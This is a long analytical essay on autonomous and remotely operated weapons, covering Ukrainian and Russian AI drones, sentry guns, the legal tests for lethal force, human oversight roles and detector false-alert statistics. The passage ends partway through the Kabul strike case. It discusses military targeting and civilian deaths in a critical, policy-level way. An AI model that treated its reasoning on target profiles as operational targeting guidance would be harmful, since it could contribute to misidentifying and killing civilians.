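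Israel's stations along the Gaza fence are simpler. Soldiers in an operations room watch the camera picture and fire "at the push of a button", according to Greenberg's *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza*. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes soldiers in a windowless room controlling the camera and machine gun of a watch post near Nahal Oz, a couple of miles away. The software may draw attention to a person, but a soldier aims and fires, so on this evidence the stations are remotely controlled rather than autonomous.

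Remotely operated weapons aren't necessarily safe for civilians. In *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans*, Carroll (2026) relays reports from human rights groups and local journalists that Israel has put remotely operated machine guns on 23 cranes inside Gaza. Unicef said that a shot from one of them hit a 12-year-old girl in the chest in her tent. If the reports are right, a human operator was in charge of each shot. What the operator could see and what orders they had would matter more to the girl's family than how autonomous the weapon was.

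### Drones that finish an attack without a radio link

Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots, and the link often fails shortly before impact. A steep dive can also break the link. Ukraine's Hornet drone, for example, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and diving steeply can turn its antenna away from the satellite.

The usual remedy for a lost signal is "target lock". Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, described it in an interview summarised in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The pilot identifies and marks a target on the video, and software then keeps the target in view and steers towards it, even if the signal drops. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russian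 forces, of a drone doing this. Ukraine also reported that some of the drones it used against Russian air bases in June 2025 used AI to carry on after losing contact.

The ICRC doesn't count such a drone as an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. This is reasonable when the lock lasts a few seconds and the target is a tank in a field. But if a child runs out from behind the tank after the signal drops, nobody can call the drone off. A buyer who hears that "a human selects every target" should ask how long the drone can fly after that selection, and what it does if it loses sight of the target and finds something similar.

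Other drones leave the selection to software. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian specialist explains that an operator can guide a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target alone. He warns that an error on a long flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. An operator who marks an area instead of a vehicle approves a category of target rather than a particular one.

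In the best-documented case of harm to civilians, a Russian Molniya drone killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, Russian operators sent the drone to the station and left the final choice of target to software that could recognise propane tanks. The drone did not reach a tank and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below.

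Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. The evidence comes largely from Ukrainian officers and investigators, who have an interest in how the world sees the attack, but much of it is physical. The drone flew in a group of about six that gave off no radio traffic. The recovered computer modules were unencrypted, so investigators could read the stored terrain images and the software's list of objects to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

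This is strong evidence that the drone could select a target without a pilot, but weaker evidence about how the software performed in the final seconds, because the drone crashed first. People chose to attack a petrol station in a city, the target profile described something that was there, and the flight control failed, so better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved anyone.

Ukraine has also used autonomous weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, told the New York Times that the country had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. These accounts seem to conflict with Zhluktenko's statement that all systems now deployed keep significant human involvement, especially in choosing targets. He may not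 have counted trials, or he may have been describing the usual practice. A News notes that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

People are already responding to the target profiles. In Zaporizhzhia, they have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes software that only recommends targets. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* proposes separate rules for such software, but warns that both it and autonomous weapons can weaken the human decisions on which the law depends.

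### Patrol robots and weapons compared

| | Patrol robot | Missile or drone defence | Sentry gun | Drone with target lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find events and report them | Stop incoming weapons | Keep people out of an area | Destroy a target that a pilot marked |
| Output | Alert, video, recorded warning | Gunfire or interceptor | Alert, spoken warning, gunfire | Explosion |
| Time to decide | Usually minutes | Seconds, or less than one on a tank | Seconds to minutes | Until the link fails, then none |
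| Can anyone undo an error? | Usually, for a false alert | No, after firing | Yes for an alert, no for a shot | No, after impact |
| Who bears the error | The person reported, or the victim of a missed event | People in aircraft or under debris; the defended people if it misses | Whoever is near the fence | People near the target or the flight path |
| When the link fails | Alerts don't arrive | A crew on the spot keeps control; a remote crew may lose it | The gun should hold its fire | The drone continues to the target |
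| What "safe stop" means | Stand still, out of the way | Another defence must take over | Lock the gun, keep the cameras on | Break off and come down where nobody is, if the design allows it |

A patrol robot can usually stop safely because the danger it adds comes from its movement. Once the K5 stops, it can't run over anyone's foot, and the site is roughly as safe as it was before the robot arrived. Exceptions include a robot that halts in a fire exit or a driveway. If the route still needs watching, a manager normally has a few minutes to send someone to cover it.

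The main danger in missile defence is the incoming missile, which keeps coming if the crew halts the gun. Halting because a track looks doubtful protects the passengers of a possible airliner, but it exposes the people on the ship or in the town below if the track is a missile. The American directive, as summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), requires a weapon that can't keep to its operator's limits to end the engagement or ask for further input. That is a sound default for an attacking weapon, but the designers of a defensive one also need to plan how to protect people after it stops, for instance with a second battery that covers the same sky or a siren that gives people time to reach a shelter.

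What a weapon should do when it loses contact with its operator also depends on whom it protects. On an unmanned vehicle, Israel's Trophy reportedly shuts down when it loses contact with its remote operator. The worst likely result is the loss of the vehicle, and the shutdown keeps the system from firing explosives near passers-by when nobody is watching. Shutting the system down on a crewed tank could get the crew killed, but they can work the switch themselves. A sentry gun can lock its trigger and leave its cameras running, because an intruder on foot takes time to cross open ground and a guard can go and look.

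## Which decisions need human judgement

A machine can often apply a legal test for using force when the test depends on something an instrument can measure, such as whether an object is inside a zone or how fast it is approaching a ship. Other tests need human judgement because they depend on what someone intends, what else is happening around them, or whether the expected harm is too great for the purpose.

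The law scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti make a similar distinction, which Brehm (2017) takes up in *Defending the Boundary*, her study of sentry weapons. Many people accept a computer that applies a rule, for example by calculating the path of a shell. It is harder to imagine one applying a standard such as "reasonable", because nobody can write down the right answer before the situation arises. The roboticist Ronald Arkin disagrees and is convinced that robots can perform more ethically than soldiers. His prediction about results may prove right in some settings. But legal duties fall on people, so somebody must be able to carry them out, whatever the machine's error rate.

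### The policing test

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) set out the test for police. They are guidance for governments, not a treaty. They also cover soldiers who exercise police powers, and a public emergency does not justify departing from them.

Officers must try non-violent means first. They may use a firearm against a person only to meet an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few related situations, such as arresting someone who presents that danger and resists. In all these cases, less extreme means must be inadequate. A shot meant to kill must also be "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to heed it, unless the delay would endanger someone or a warning would be pointless. After a shooting, they must report it and ensure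 that anyone injured gets medical help. Governments may not punish an officer who, in line with these principles, refuses an order to use force, but this safeguard requires an officer who is in a position to refuse.

A machine could correctly detect that a person has a weapon, wears an enemy uniform and has ignored a warning, yet shooting that person could still be unlawful. Brehm draws on European Court of Human Rights rulings about shootings along the buffer zone that divides Cyprus. They indicate that the authorities must assess whether lethal force is absolutely necessary against the particular individual, even if that person shows any of these signs of danger.

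Brehm adds that taking guards away from a fence removes one of the main reasons for shooting, since a machine has no life to defend. A guard who shoots at a man running towards him with a knife may be saving his own life, but if the same man ran at an unattended gun, he would probably only damage it, unless there were people close behind it. Heyns (2013) warned the UN in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that autonomous weapons would bring particular risks of unlawful killing in domestic policing, because they would have difficulty meeting its stricter requirements.

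### The tests in armed conflict

In armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy combatants because of their status, even if those combatants pose no threat at that moment. A machine could rely largely on a list of permitted categories to target tanks and warships. Such a list is much less useful for targeting people, because whether someone belongs in a category often depends on what they are doing and why.

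Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The treaties don't define that phrase, so the ICRC's 2009 *Interpretive Guidance* proposes three conditions, all of which must hold. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. The link between the act and the harm must be direct. The act must also be designed to support one side against another.

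Sensors help least in judging the purpose of an act. A shopkeeper who shoots at soldiers to stop them murdering his family isn't taking part in hostilities, because he is defending others against violence that the law of war forbids. Rioters who attack the police to protest against the authorities and robbers who exploit a breakdown of order aren't taking part either. The ICRC recommends that soldiers ask whether the conduct, in its circumstances, can reasonably be perceived as designed to help one side by harming the other.

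Judging when participation starts and stops is also difficult. It can begin well before the first shot, for instance when a civilian loads bombs onto an aircraft for a particular attack, and it includes the journey there and back. It ends when the person has physically separated from the operation, for example by hiding the weapons and going back to other activities. A civilian who joins in several times loses and regains protection each time. The ICRC defends this "revolving door" on the ground that even repeated participation doesn't reliably predict what a civilian will do next. Members of organised armed groups don't regain protection between operations, since they can be attacked for as long as their continuous function is to fight. A weapon programmed to attack everyone on a stored list of people who fired a rifle last month would therefore attack some who had regained their protection.

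The guidance isn't binding, and not every army follows it. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts it with the approach in the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*. Software that incorporated one army's reading of direct participation could give the wrong answer if another army used it.

When soldiers can't tell whether someone is a civilian, or whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities, they must presume that the person is protected from attack. The ICRC doesn't expect the certainty of a criminal trial. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the available information, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would do to soldiers or civilians. The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, whose argument Brehm discusses, think that software could measure doubt and hold fire when it exceeds a set level. But this covers only the doubts that the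 software can measure. A program might calculate a 99% probability that an object is a rifle and have no estimate of whether the person holding it is guarding goats. Soldiers can still use force under the policing test against a dangerous civilian who isn't clearly taking part in hostilities.

Fighters gain protection when they surrender, or when wounds or capture put them out of action.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The two have no common unit. If destroying a mortar would probably injure the family next door, the commander has to judge how much the mortar matters, which depends on whether it is about to fire on a crowded hospital or an empty hill. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest giving the weapon a maximum level of civilian harm that its software adjusts to circumstances.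 That would work only to the extent that the software could track changes in the military advantage, which depends on plans and events elsewhere.

Attackers must also do everything feasible to check the target beforehand, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A crew can't meet the duty to cancel unless someone is in a position to notice either problem.

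### Which test applies where

The policing test comes from human rights law, which, according to the ICRC, applies in both war and peace. The law of war applies only during armed conflict, so the policing test is the only one that applies in peacetime. During a conflict, both tests can apply in the same town on the same day, and lawyers disagree about the boundary between them. *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013) reports on a meeting at which the ICRC put five difficult cases to 22 experts. Some lawyers would let the law of war displace the policing test throughout an armed conflict. Others consider how much control the forces have over the area and how intense the violence is there.

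One case concerned an isolated fighter who was asleep. Under the law of war, soldiers may kill him, provided they take precautions and don't cause excessive harm to civilians. Under the policing test, they must arrest him unless he poses an imminent threat to life, which a sleeping man doesn't. The policing test also allows fewer bystander deaths, calls for less-lethal weapons where possible, and requires an investigation at least whenever someone alleges an unlawful killing. A supervisor who picks the wrong test could therefore approve a killing that the law forbids, even if they know exactly who the man is.

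Police checkpoints come under the policing test. At a military checkpoint in a war zone, soldiers usually don't know who is in an approaching car. Many armies respond in steps, starting with warnings, though some don't concede that the policing test binds them. Operators of a machine would be wise to do the same, because a driver who fails to stop may have bad brakes. A gun set to fire on any car that crosses a line would fire on that driver as well as on an attacker.

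A state may remain responsible for a checkpoint that its own soldiers don't staff. In *Jaloud v The Netherlands* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held that a death at a checkpoint in Iraq fell within Dutch jurisdiction, although the Netherlands argued that Iraqi forces were in charge there. Brehm considers it uncertain whether operating an autonomous weapon abroad would by itself give a state human rights duties towards the people in the weapon's range.

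An army occupying a town has to keep public order as well as fight, so it may have to arrest a thief and repel an armed attack on the same day. The ICRC's guidance describes an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and sends targeting information to an air force by phone. He is probably taking a direct part in hostilities. But if the opposing side firmly controls the area, its troops may be able to capture him without extra risk to themselves or others, and the ICRC argues that they should then use no more force than necessary. This was among the most controversial parts of the guidance. Some of the experts consulted thought soldiers may kill such a person only if capture is impossible, while others thought soldiers had no duty to capture him at all.

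In peacetime, guarding a border is police work, even when soldiers do it. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robot reportedly treated anyone who entered its zone as an enemy, but not everyone who crosses the demilitarized zone is one. A North Korean soldier walked across it in 2015 to defect, and a South Korean civilian has crossed it too.

The European court rejected a similar logic in cases about the East German border, where fences and warning signs surrounded the mines. It objected to the automatic and indiscriminate effect of the mines and of the trip-wire devices on the fence, and to guards' orders to "annihilate border violators". It also ruled against Turkey after a boy followed his sheep into a minefield around a security post and lost a leg. The court accepted that the mines were meant to protect the security forces, but they lay on a village's grazing land, and the fence, signs and warnings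 to villagers were clearly insufficient. So anyone defending a perimeter with a weapon that fires at every human shape would have to keep out everyone it may not lawfully kill.

When police raid the house of an armed gang, the policing test applies however many guns the gang has. A military raid on an armed group's headquarters during heavy fighting comes under the law of war. The ICRC describes a case between these two, in which an insurgent commander leaves his weapons and uniform behind to visit relatives in government-controlled territory. He remains a lawful target, but the forces sent after him may be able to arrest him, and his relatives are civilians.

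The test can also change during an operation, so the people in charge of a machine need to notice when it does. One proposal is to program autonomous weapons to follow human rights law at all times, on the theory that it is always stricter than the law of war. Brehm doubts that anyone can adequately encode a whole body of law, and points out that human rights law isn't stricter in every respect. The law of war never allows direct attacks on civilians, whereas human rights law allows lethal force against anyone if it is absolutely necessary for a legitimate purpose.

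### Ten decisions and the person each one needs

Whether a decision needs a person depends on the kind of judgement involved, and that person must step in earlier when an error is less likely to be undone. If staff can correct a mistake before it hurts anyone, a later check may be enough. The table applies this to ten decisions. The roles in the last column are recommended minimums drawn from the legal tests, and local law may require more.

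| Decision | Judgement involved | Can anyone undo an error? | Minimum human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route | Where and when the machine can move safely among people | Yes, unless it hits someone | A person sets the area and hours; people nearby can stop it |
| Observing | Whether the purpose justifies the intrusion | Only partly, because people have already lost some privacy | A person decides beforehand what to record and for how long |
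| Storing an identity | Whether there is a reason to keep this person's details | Only if nobody has copied or used them | A person approves each entry on a watch list |
| Labelling someone suspicious | What the person intends | Yes, until someone acts on the label | The machine may flag an event; a person decides whether to suspect anyone |
| Giving a voice warning | Whether the person should be there and can understand | Usually, with an apology | Veto for a routine message; approval for any threat of force |
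| Blocking a path | Whether the person has a right or an urgent need to pass | Yes, if someone quickly lets them through | Approval, with someone able to release the person at once |
| Calling armed police | How dangerous the person really is | Only until officers act on the report | Approval by someone who has checked the evidence |
| Using less-lethal force | Whether force is necessary, and how it may affect this person and bystanders | Often not | A trained person decides on each use, with a live view |
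| Using lethal force | Policing: imminent threat and alternatives. War: status, conduct and civilian harm | No | A person decides on each use against people or near civilians |
| Ceasing fire | Whether the threat has ended or someone has surrendered | Usually, by firing again, but the delay may cost lives | The machine may stop by itself; a person can always stop it and decides whether an attack resumes |

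The row on blocking a path covers a machine that singles someone out and stands in their way. It doesn't cover a locked gate, which blocks people without anyone's approval but which few would object to. Even a short stop restricts freedom of movement, and the European court regards the difference between that and detention as one of degree. In one case, border staff at an airport in Azerbaijan held a passenger because of a database error. The court didn't count this as detention, because it lasted no longer than the formalities required. A human official corrected the error in time, but a robot with the same faulty data and no official supervising it might have held him much longer.

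A mistaken call to armed police can be more dangerous than other false alerts, because officers who expect a gunman may have only seconds to react to a man holding a phone. The person who approves the call should therefore tell the dispatcher what is uncertain, for example that the camera showed a long object that might be an umbrella.

Brehm argues that a sentry weapon needs essentially the same individual human control whether its ammunition is lethal or not. Manufacturers sometimes present less-lethal weapons, such as TechnoRobot's RiotBot, which could fire more than 700 pepper rounds a minute, as a milder option that needs less oversight. The UN principles encourage police to have such weapons but also require careful control over their use. The effect depends on the victim as well as the weapon, and the European court has dealt with a demonstrator's death from a tear-gas grenade. Brehm's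 argument is persuasive because a camera is unlikely to reveal that an intruder has asthma or is pregnant, and the operator may have to find out by talking to them.

Stopping an attack requires less human involvement than starting one. If a machine stops without permission, the people it was attacking will usually still be alive, and it could attack them later. Missile defence is the main exception, because people on the ground may die if the gun stops at the wrong moment. The crew needs to be able to stop the gun, but shouldn't have to approve each time it resumes firing during a salvo.

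### Judging each attack or setting limits beforehand

The policing test leaves little room for judgement in advance. Brehm concludes that a person must be actively engaged in every use of force. She leaves open one narrow case, taken from Heyns, in which a hostage-taker shows himself for a split second and a human sniper would be too slow. A machine could time the shot, but people would already have chosen the target, judged the threat and made sure the weapon couldn't mistake a hostage for him.

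The dispute over timing is mainly about armed conflict. Schmitt and Thurnher think that people can exercise the necessary judgement when they plan the mission, by setting what the weapon may attack and how much doubt and civilian harm to allow. The law of war gives this view some support, because it tolerates some mistakes and incidental deaths and doesn't set a procedure for deciding on an attack. Armies also already use cruise missiles, which strike long after the last human decision.

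Lieblich and Benvenisti reply that the law requires attackers to do what is reasonable and feasible in the situation, which nobody can know in advance. They therefore consider it unlawful to leave the final decision to algorithms that nobody can alter as events unfold. This needn't rule out a cruise missile, as long as people limit its flight and surroundings narrowly enough. The law scholar Peter Margulies takes a middle position. He wouldn't require people to approve each target, but would limit the area and time in which the weapon operates and have people check and adjust it frequently.

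Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one attack. The drafters of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions reportedly considered that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers someone. If a sentry gun directly endangers each person it selects, every selection is a separate attack that someone must judge, so the gun can have almost no autonomy. If the attack instead begins when the crew switches the gun on, as the ICRC argues, a single judgement has to cover everyone who might match the target profile, including people who aren't in the area yet. Brehm would require active human control over each attack, either continuous or through frequent checks.

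Supervisors also need to know how much the commander decided beforehand. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) is about civilians who launch autonomous cyberattacks, but its main idea also applies to weapons. It proposes grading a system by how many of the operative decisions a person has fixed at launch, and it finds that existing technical tools for governing AI don't record this. An order to destroy the radar at a given site leaves a weapon little to decide, while an order to protect the base leaves it nearly every decision, even though a person gave both orders.

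Deciding in advance works best when the relevant facts are unlikely to change, as may be the case for a warship on open water. A person's legal protection can change in seconds, which is one reason the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to military objects. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC renewed its call in November 2026 for a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people, after states agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument without settling whether it will be binding.

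### A man who picks up a rifle and drops it

Suppose an army base stands beside a village during an armed conflict, and a gun on the base's wall can fire by itself. A man comes out of a house, picks up a rifle, holds it for fifteen seconds, drops it and walks away.

Under the policing test, a man carrying a rifle is a lawful target only if he threatens someone's life. A guard could tell him to put the rifle down, and he could comply. Under the law of war, whether he is a lawful target depends on who he is and what he intends.

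| The man | While he holds the rifle | After he drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A farmer moving it away from his children | Protected | Protected |
| A civilian preparing to shoot at the base | Open to attack | Protected once he has left the operation |
| A member of an armed group whose function is to fight | Open to attack | Still open to attack, unless he surrenders or is out of action |
| Someone whose status and purpose remain unclear | Presumed protected | Presumed protected |

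All four could look the same on camera. Dropping the rifle doesn't prove that a person is no longer a threat, because the would-be shooter may be running to fetch a better weapon and the fighter may be on his way to rejoin his group.

Now suppose the commander exercised judgement earlier, and set the gun to fire at anyone with a rifle within 200 metres of the wall between midnight and four. The gun might kill the farmer in the first second. If it hasn't fired by the time he drops the rifle, he no longer matches the profile and the gun holds its fire, perhaps faster than a person would. Early limits can therefore protect him after he drops the rifle, but not while he is carrying it for an innocent reason.

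The commander could do better by limiting the gun to people who are shooting at the base. Like a missile defence, it would then respond to an attack in progress, and it would spare the farmer. But it could no longer stop the would-be shooter before his first shot, and it could still mistake a villager firing at a wild dog near the wall for an attacker. Frequent checks of the kind Margulies proposes wouldn't help much, since even a check every minute could miss the whole episode.

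An operator who has to judge each attack can use the fifteen seconds to watch, speak through a loudspeaker or ask a patrol what is happening in the village. If the man does mean to shoot, a soldier may die while the operator waits. The operator may also guess wrong. But only someone who is watching at the time can apply the doubt rule to this man. If the operator approves a shot in the fifth second, the grounds for it may have gone by the sixteenth, so the operator must be able to withdraw approval until the gun fires.

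## How often a machine will be wrong about civilians

Even if a seller truthfully describes a gun detector as "99% accurate", nearly all the people it flags at a railway station could be unarmed, because almost nobody there has a gun. Anyone who decides how people will supervise such a machine therefore needs to estimate how many people it will wrongly flag where it will be used.

### Sensitivity, specificity and base rate

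A gun detector's sensitivity is the share of people with a gun whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of people without a gun whom it does not flag. The base rate is the share of people at the detector's location who have a gun. A maker can measure sensitivity and specificity in a test, but the base rate depends on where the customer puts the detector.

In an invented example, 100,000 people pass through a station in one day, and 10 of them carry a gun. A gun detector correctly classifies 99% of both armed and unarmed people. It flags about 10 armed people and 1% of the 99,990 unarmed people, or about 1,000, so only about 1% of its alerts are right.

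Statisticians call the share of alerts that are right the positive predictive value, and engineers who work on image recognition call it precision:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

When threats are rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would add only one true alert every ten days at the station. For even half of the alerts to be right, the detector could wrongly mark only about one unarmed person in 10,000, a specificity of 99.99%. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a broken detector that never raised an alert would be right about 99,990 of the 100,000 people and so would score better than the working one.

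Suppose a person checks every alert and passes 95% of the true ones. The result depends on how many false alerts they reject, which might be 95% if they can look through a second camera but 60% if they see only the poor image that triggered the false alert.

| | Alerts about armed people | Alerts about unarmed people | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
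| After a check that rejects 95% of false alerts | 9.4 | 50 | 16% |
| After a check that rejects 60% of false alerts | 9.4 | 400 | 2% |

Even the better check flags about five unarmed people for every armed one. That may be acceptable for a patrol robot if a guard then walks over and looks. If the guard is also right 95% of the time about both groups, and doesn't repeat the check's mistakes, 78% of the alerts the guard confirms will be right, though the two checks together will miss about one armed person in ten. A weapon that fired after the better check would shoot about 50 unarmed people a day. A 16% chance of being right would also fall far short of what the law of war requires, since soldiers must presume that a person is protected when there is doubt.

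In a closed zone where 500 of the 1,000 objects are hostile, the same detector marks 495 hostile objects and five harmless ones, so 99% of its alerts are right. A good record on a battlefield or over open sea is therefore weak evidence of how the detector will perform in a station, even if the software is identical. Using it in the closed zone isn't necessarily safe either, because the five harmless objects could be airliners.

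### Armed people who are no threat

Suppose eight of the ten armed people at the station are plain-clothes police, guards going home or owners with permits, and the other two mean harm. Then about one alert in 500 (0.2%) concerns a threat. The better human check raises that to about 3%, because it can rule out people without guns but not those who carry them lawfully.

Where many people carry guns, more of the detector's gun alerts will be correct, but the alerts will be less useful for finding dangerous people. If 2,000 of the 100,000 people at a rural market are armed and two of the armed people mean harm, two thirds of the alerts will correctly identify a gun, but only about one in 1,500 will concern someone dangerous.

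French officials had a similar difficulty when police and transport operators tried video detection software at the 2024 Paris Olympics. The official evaluation, on the government website Vie publique, separates "technical" false positives, in which the software misreads the picture, from "operational" ones, in which it correctly reports something nobody needed to know, such as an authorised worker on the railway tracks. A seller who counts only technical errors can quote a much lower false-positive rate than operators will experience, so a buyer should ask for both figures.

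### Measured error rates

Many published figures come from tests that resemble the closed zone more than the station. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a weapon detector trained at Romania's Military Technical Academy. The detector had a precision of 94.3% and a sensitivity of 90.2% on 2,191 test images, but only 444 of those images contained no weapon.

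Those figures allow a rough estimate for the station. If each of the other 1,747 images showed one weapon, the detector found about 1,580 weapons and made about 95 false detections. If the false detections were spread evenly over all the images, about 4% of the images had one. At that rate, with one image per passer-by, the station would get about 4,300 false alerts a day and nine true ones, so precision would fall from 94% to 0.2%. The station's actual precision could be higher or lower, because the false detections may not have been spread evenly.

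Video gives a detector many chances to be wrong about the same person. If it wrongly marks 1% of single frames and the errors are independent, someone in view for 30 frames has a 26% chance of setting off at least one false alert. Dumitru and Spînu therefore require several frames to agree before the system raises an alarm. For fire and smoke, this and other filters cut the false-alarm rate from 52% to 4%. The method is sensible, but it mainly removes brief errors. An object that looks like a gun in one frame, such as the bag of crisps that set off an American school's detector in 2025, may well look like one in the next.

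Field results are more useful because they reflect how often people actually carry weapons. In 2024 New York's police tried scanners made by Evolv at 20 subway stations for 30 days. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that 2,749 scans produced 118 false alerts, a rate of 4.29%, and found 12 knives and no guns. The police didn't say whether the knives were illegal. At that rate, the illustrative station would have about 4,300 false alerts a day, close to the estimate from the Romanian test.

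The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford lawyers, called the pilot "objectively a failure". The false alerts are better evidence for that view than the fact that the scanners found no guns. If one passenger in 10,000 carries a gun, the police would expect only about 0.3 armed passengers in 2,749 scans. The result also can't show how many guns the scanners miss. The police didn't report how many passengers refused a scan, and someone with a gun has an obvious reason to refuse.

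Gunshot detectors can achieve much higher precision. In San Jose, California, a system from the company Flock Safety sent police 123 alerts in the first four months of a pilot in 2023. According to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024), the city confirmed 50% of the alerts as gunfire and 34% as false, with fireworks, construction and backfiring cars among the causes. Precision was therefore between 50% and 66%, depending on the unresolved alerts. A likely reason for the higher precision is that loud bangs are uncommon and a fair share of them are shots in the neighbourhoods a city chooses for such a pilot. Even so, officers who responded to these alerts expecting a gunman would have found none at least a third of the time.

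Missed threats are harder to count. The French evaluation explains that someone would have to watch all the video and compare it with the software's alerts, which the operators rarely did. At one Paralympic venue, the software detected two police patrols entering a restricted area, and the evaluators asked whether there had been others. The police checked only after this request and found none. The software had therefore missed no patrols, but two is a very small sample.

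The evaluators wanted staff to stage events, such as abandoning a bag or entering a closed area, and see whether the software reacted. A buyer can ask for the same tests. Without them, the French trial couldn't settle much. The Sénat, France's upper house, judged the results too limited and piecemeal to justify either keeping the system or dropping it, although every organisation that had used the software praised it.

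### What a test without errors can prove

If a detector makes no errors in n trials with unarmed people, its real error rate could still be above zero, because it may have avoided errors by chance. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians treat 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the error rate.

If a machine makes no errors in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.1%, which at the station still allows up to 100 false alerts a day. Lowering the limit to one false alert a day would take about 300,000 trials without an error. A single error in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, or nearly 160 false alerts a day.

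The same rule applies to missed guns, and testers usually have far fewer trials with armed people. If 30 volunteers walk past with a replica gun and the detector catches every one, it may still miss up to 10% of guns. A claim of zero errors means little without the number of trials. For example, Dumitru and Spînu report that the face recognition part of their system never accepted a stranger as a known person, which is more reassuring the more strangers' faces they tried.

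The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames of ten volunteers in a car park are closer to ten trials than to 3,000, because each volunteer has the same coat, build and bag in every frame. An inspector should ask how many different people, days and camera positions the test covered.

### From the test to the street

The 3/n limit holds only if the place of use resembles the test. The French evaluators found that results in real use generally differed from those in the laboratory. One reason was that the software depends on features of its training pictures, such as how large people appear, and the operators' cameras were mounted differently. The Paris police tried using the software to detect people who had fallen to the ground, but dropped the function before the Games because it confused them with any object of about the same size. A patrol robot meant to notice someone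 lying on a pavement has to do the same task with a moving camera.

Gun detectors have an extra problem because real pictures of armed people in public places are scarce. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) describes training data drawn from films, the web and AI-generated pictures, with some surveillance backgrounds. Film pictures may be a poor guide to real cases, because actors tend to hold guns in plain view, while a person in public may have one half hidden under a coat. The paper also reports that existing methods typically have high rates of both false alerts and misses in unpredictable public spaces.

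Software can check for signs that conditions have changed, but this takes time. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested two monitoring tools on a model trained on one collection of overhead images and then given images from another. Both tools detected the change more reliably in larger batches, and one of their methods rarely detected it in small ones. Larger batches take longer to collect, and a weapon might fire at several people before the monitor has enough images to raise a warning.

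A trial at the actual site, with the machine's output going only to people who check it, gives a better estimate of the error rate than any test elsewhere. The trial should include the conditions most likely to cause errors, such as a football crowd or the first cold week of winter, when people start wearing heavy coats. Even then, the estimate will be much more reliable for false alerts than for misses, because real attackers are very rare.

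### The Kabul strike of August 2021

People misjudge civilians too, even with good cameras and hours to watch. An American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 and a missile strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab in 2026 are two of the best-documented cases. Neither strike is known to have been carried out by an autonomous weapon. In Kabul, people chose which car to hit, and in Minab, people reviewed the target in several stages.

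On 26 August 2021, an attack at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, the Americans were expecting another attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. According to a briefing by General Kenneth McKenzie, whose command ran the operation (U.S. Central Command, 2021), a Corolla arrived at a compound linked to the group at 8:52 a.m. As many as six drones had been watching the compound that morning, and the strike team, working from Qatar, followed the car for eight hours.

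| What the drones saw | How the team read it | What investigators concluded |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla stopped at the compound, and its occupants collected a bag | This was the car in the reports | The car and its driver posed no threat |
| Men loaded the boot outside an aid organisation's office | They were loading explosives | The contents posed no risk to American forces |
| A man approached the car after it had backed into a courtyard | He was a fellow plotter | The team had misjudged who was in the target area |
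| A few partly hidden shapes moved in the courtyard | The team reported only two men | Civilians were present, including children |
| A large fireball followed the missile | Explosives in the car had gone off | Gas from a propane tank had most likely caught fire |

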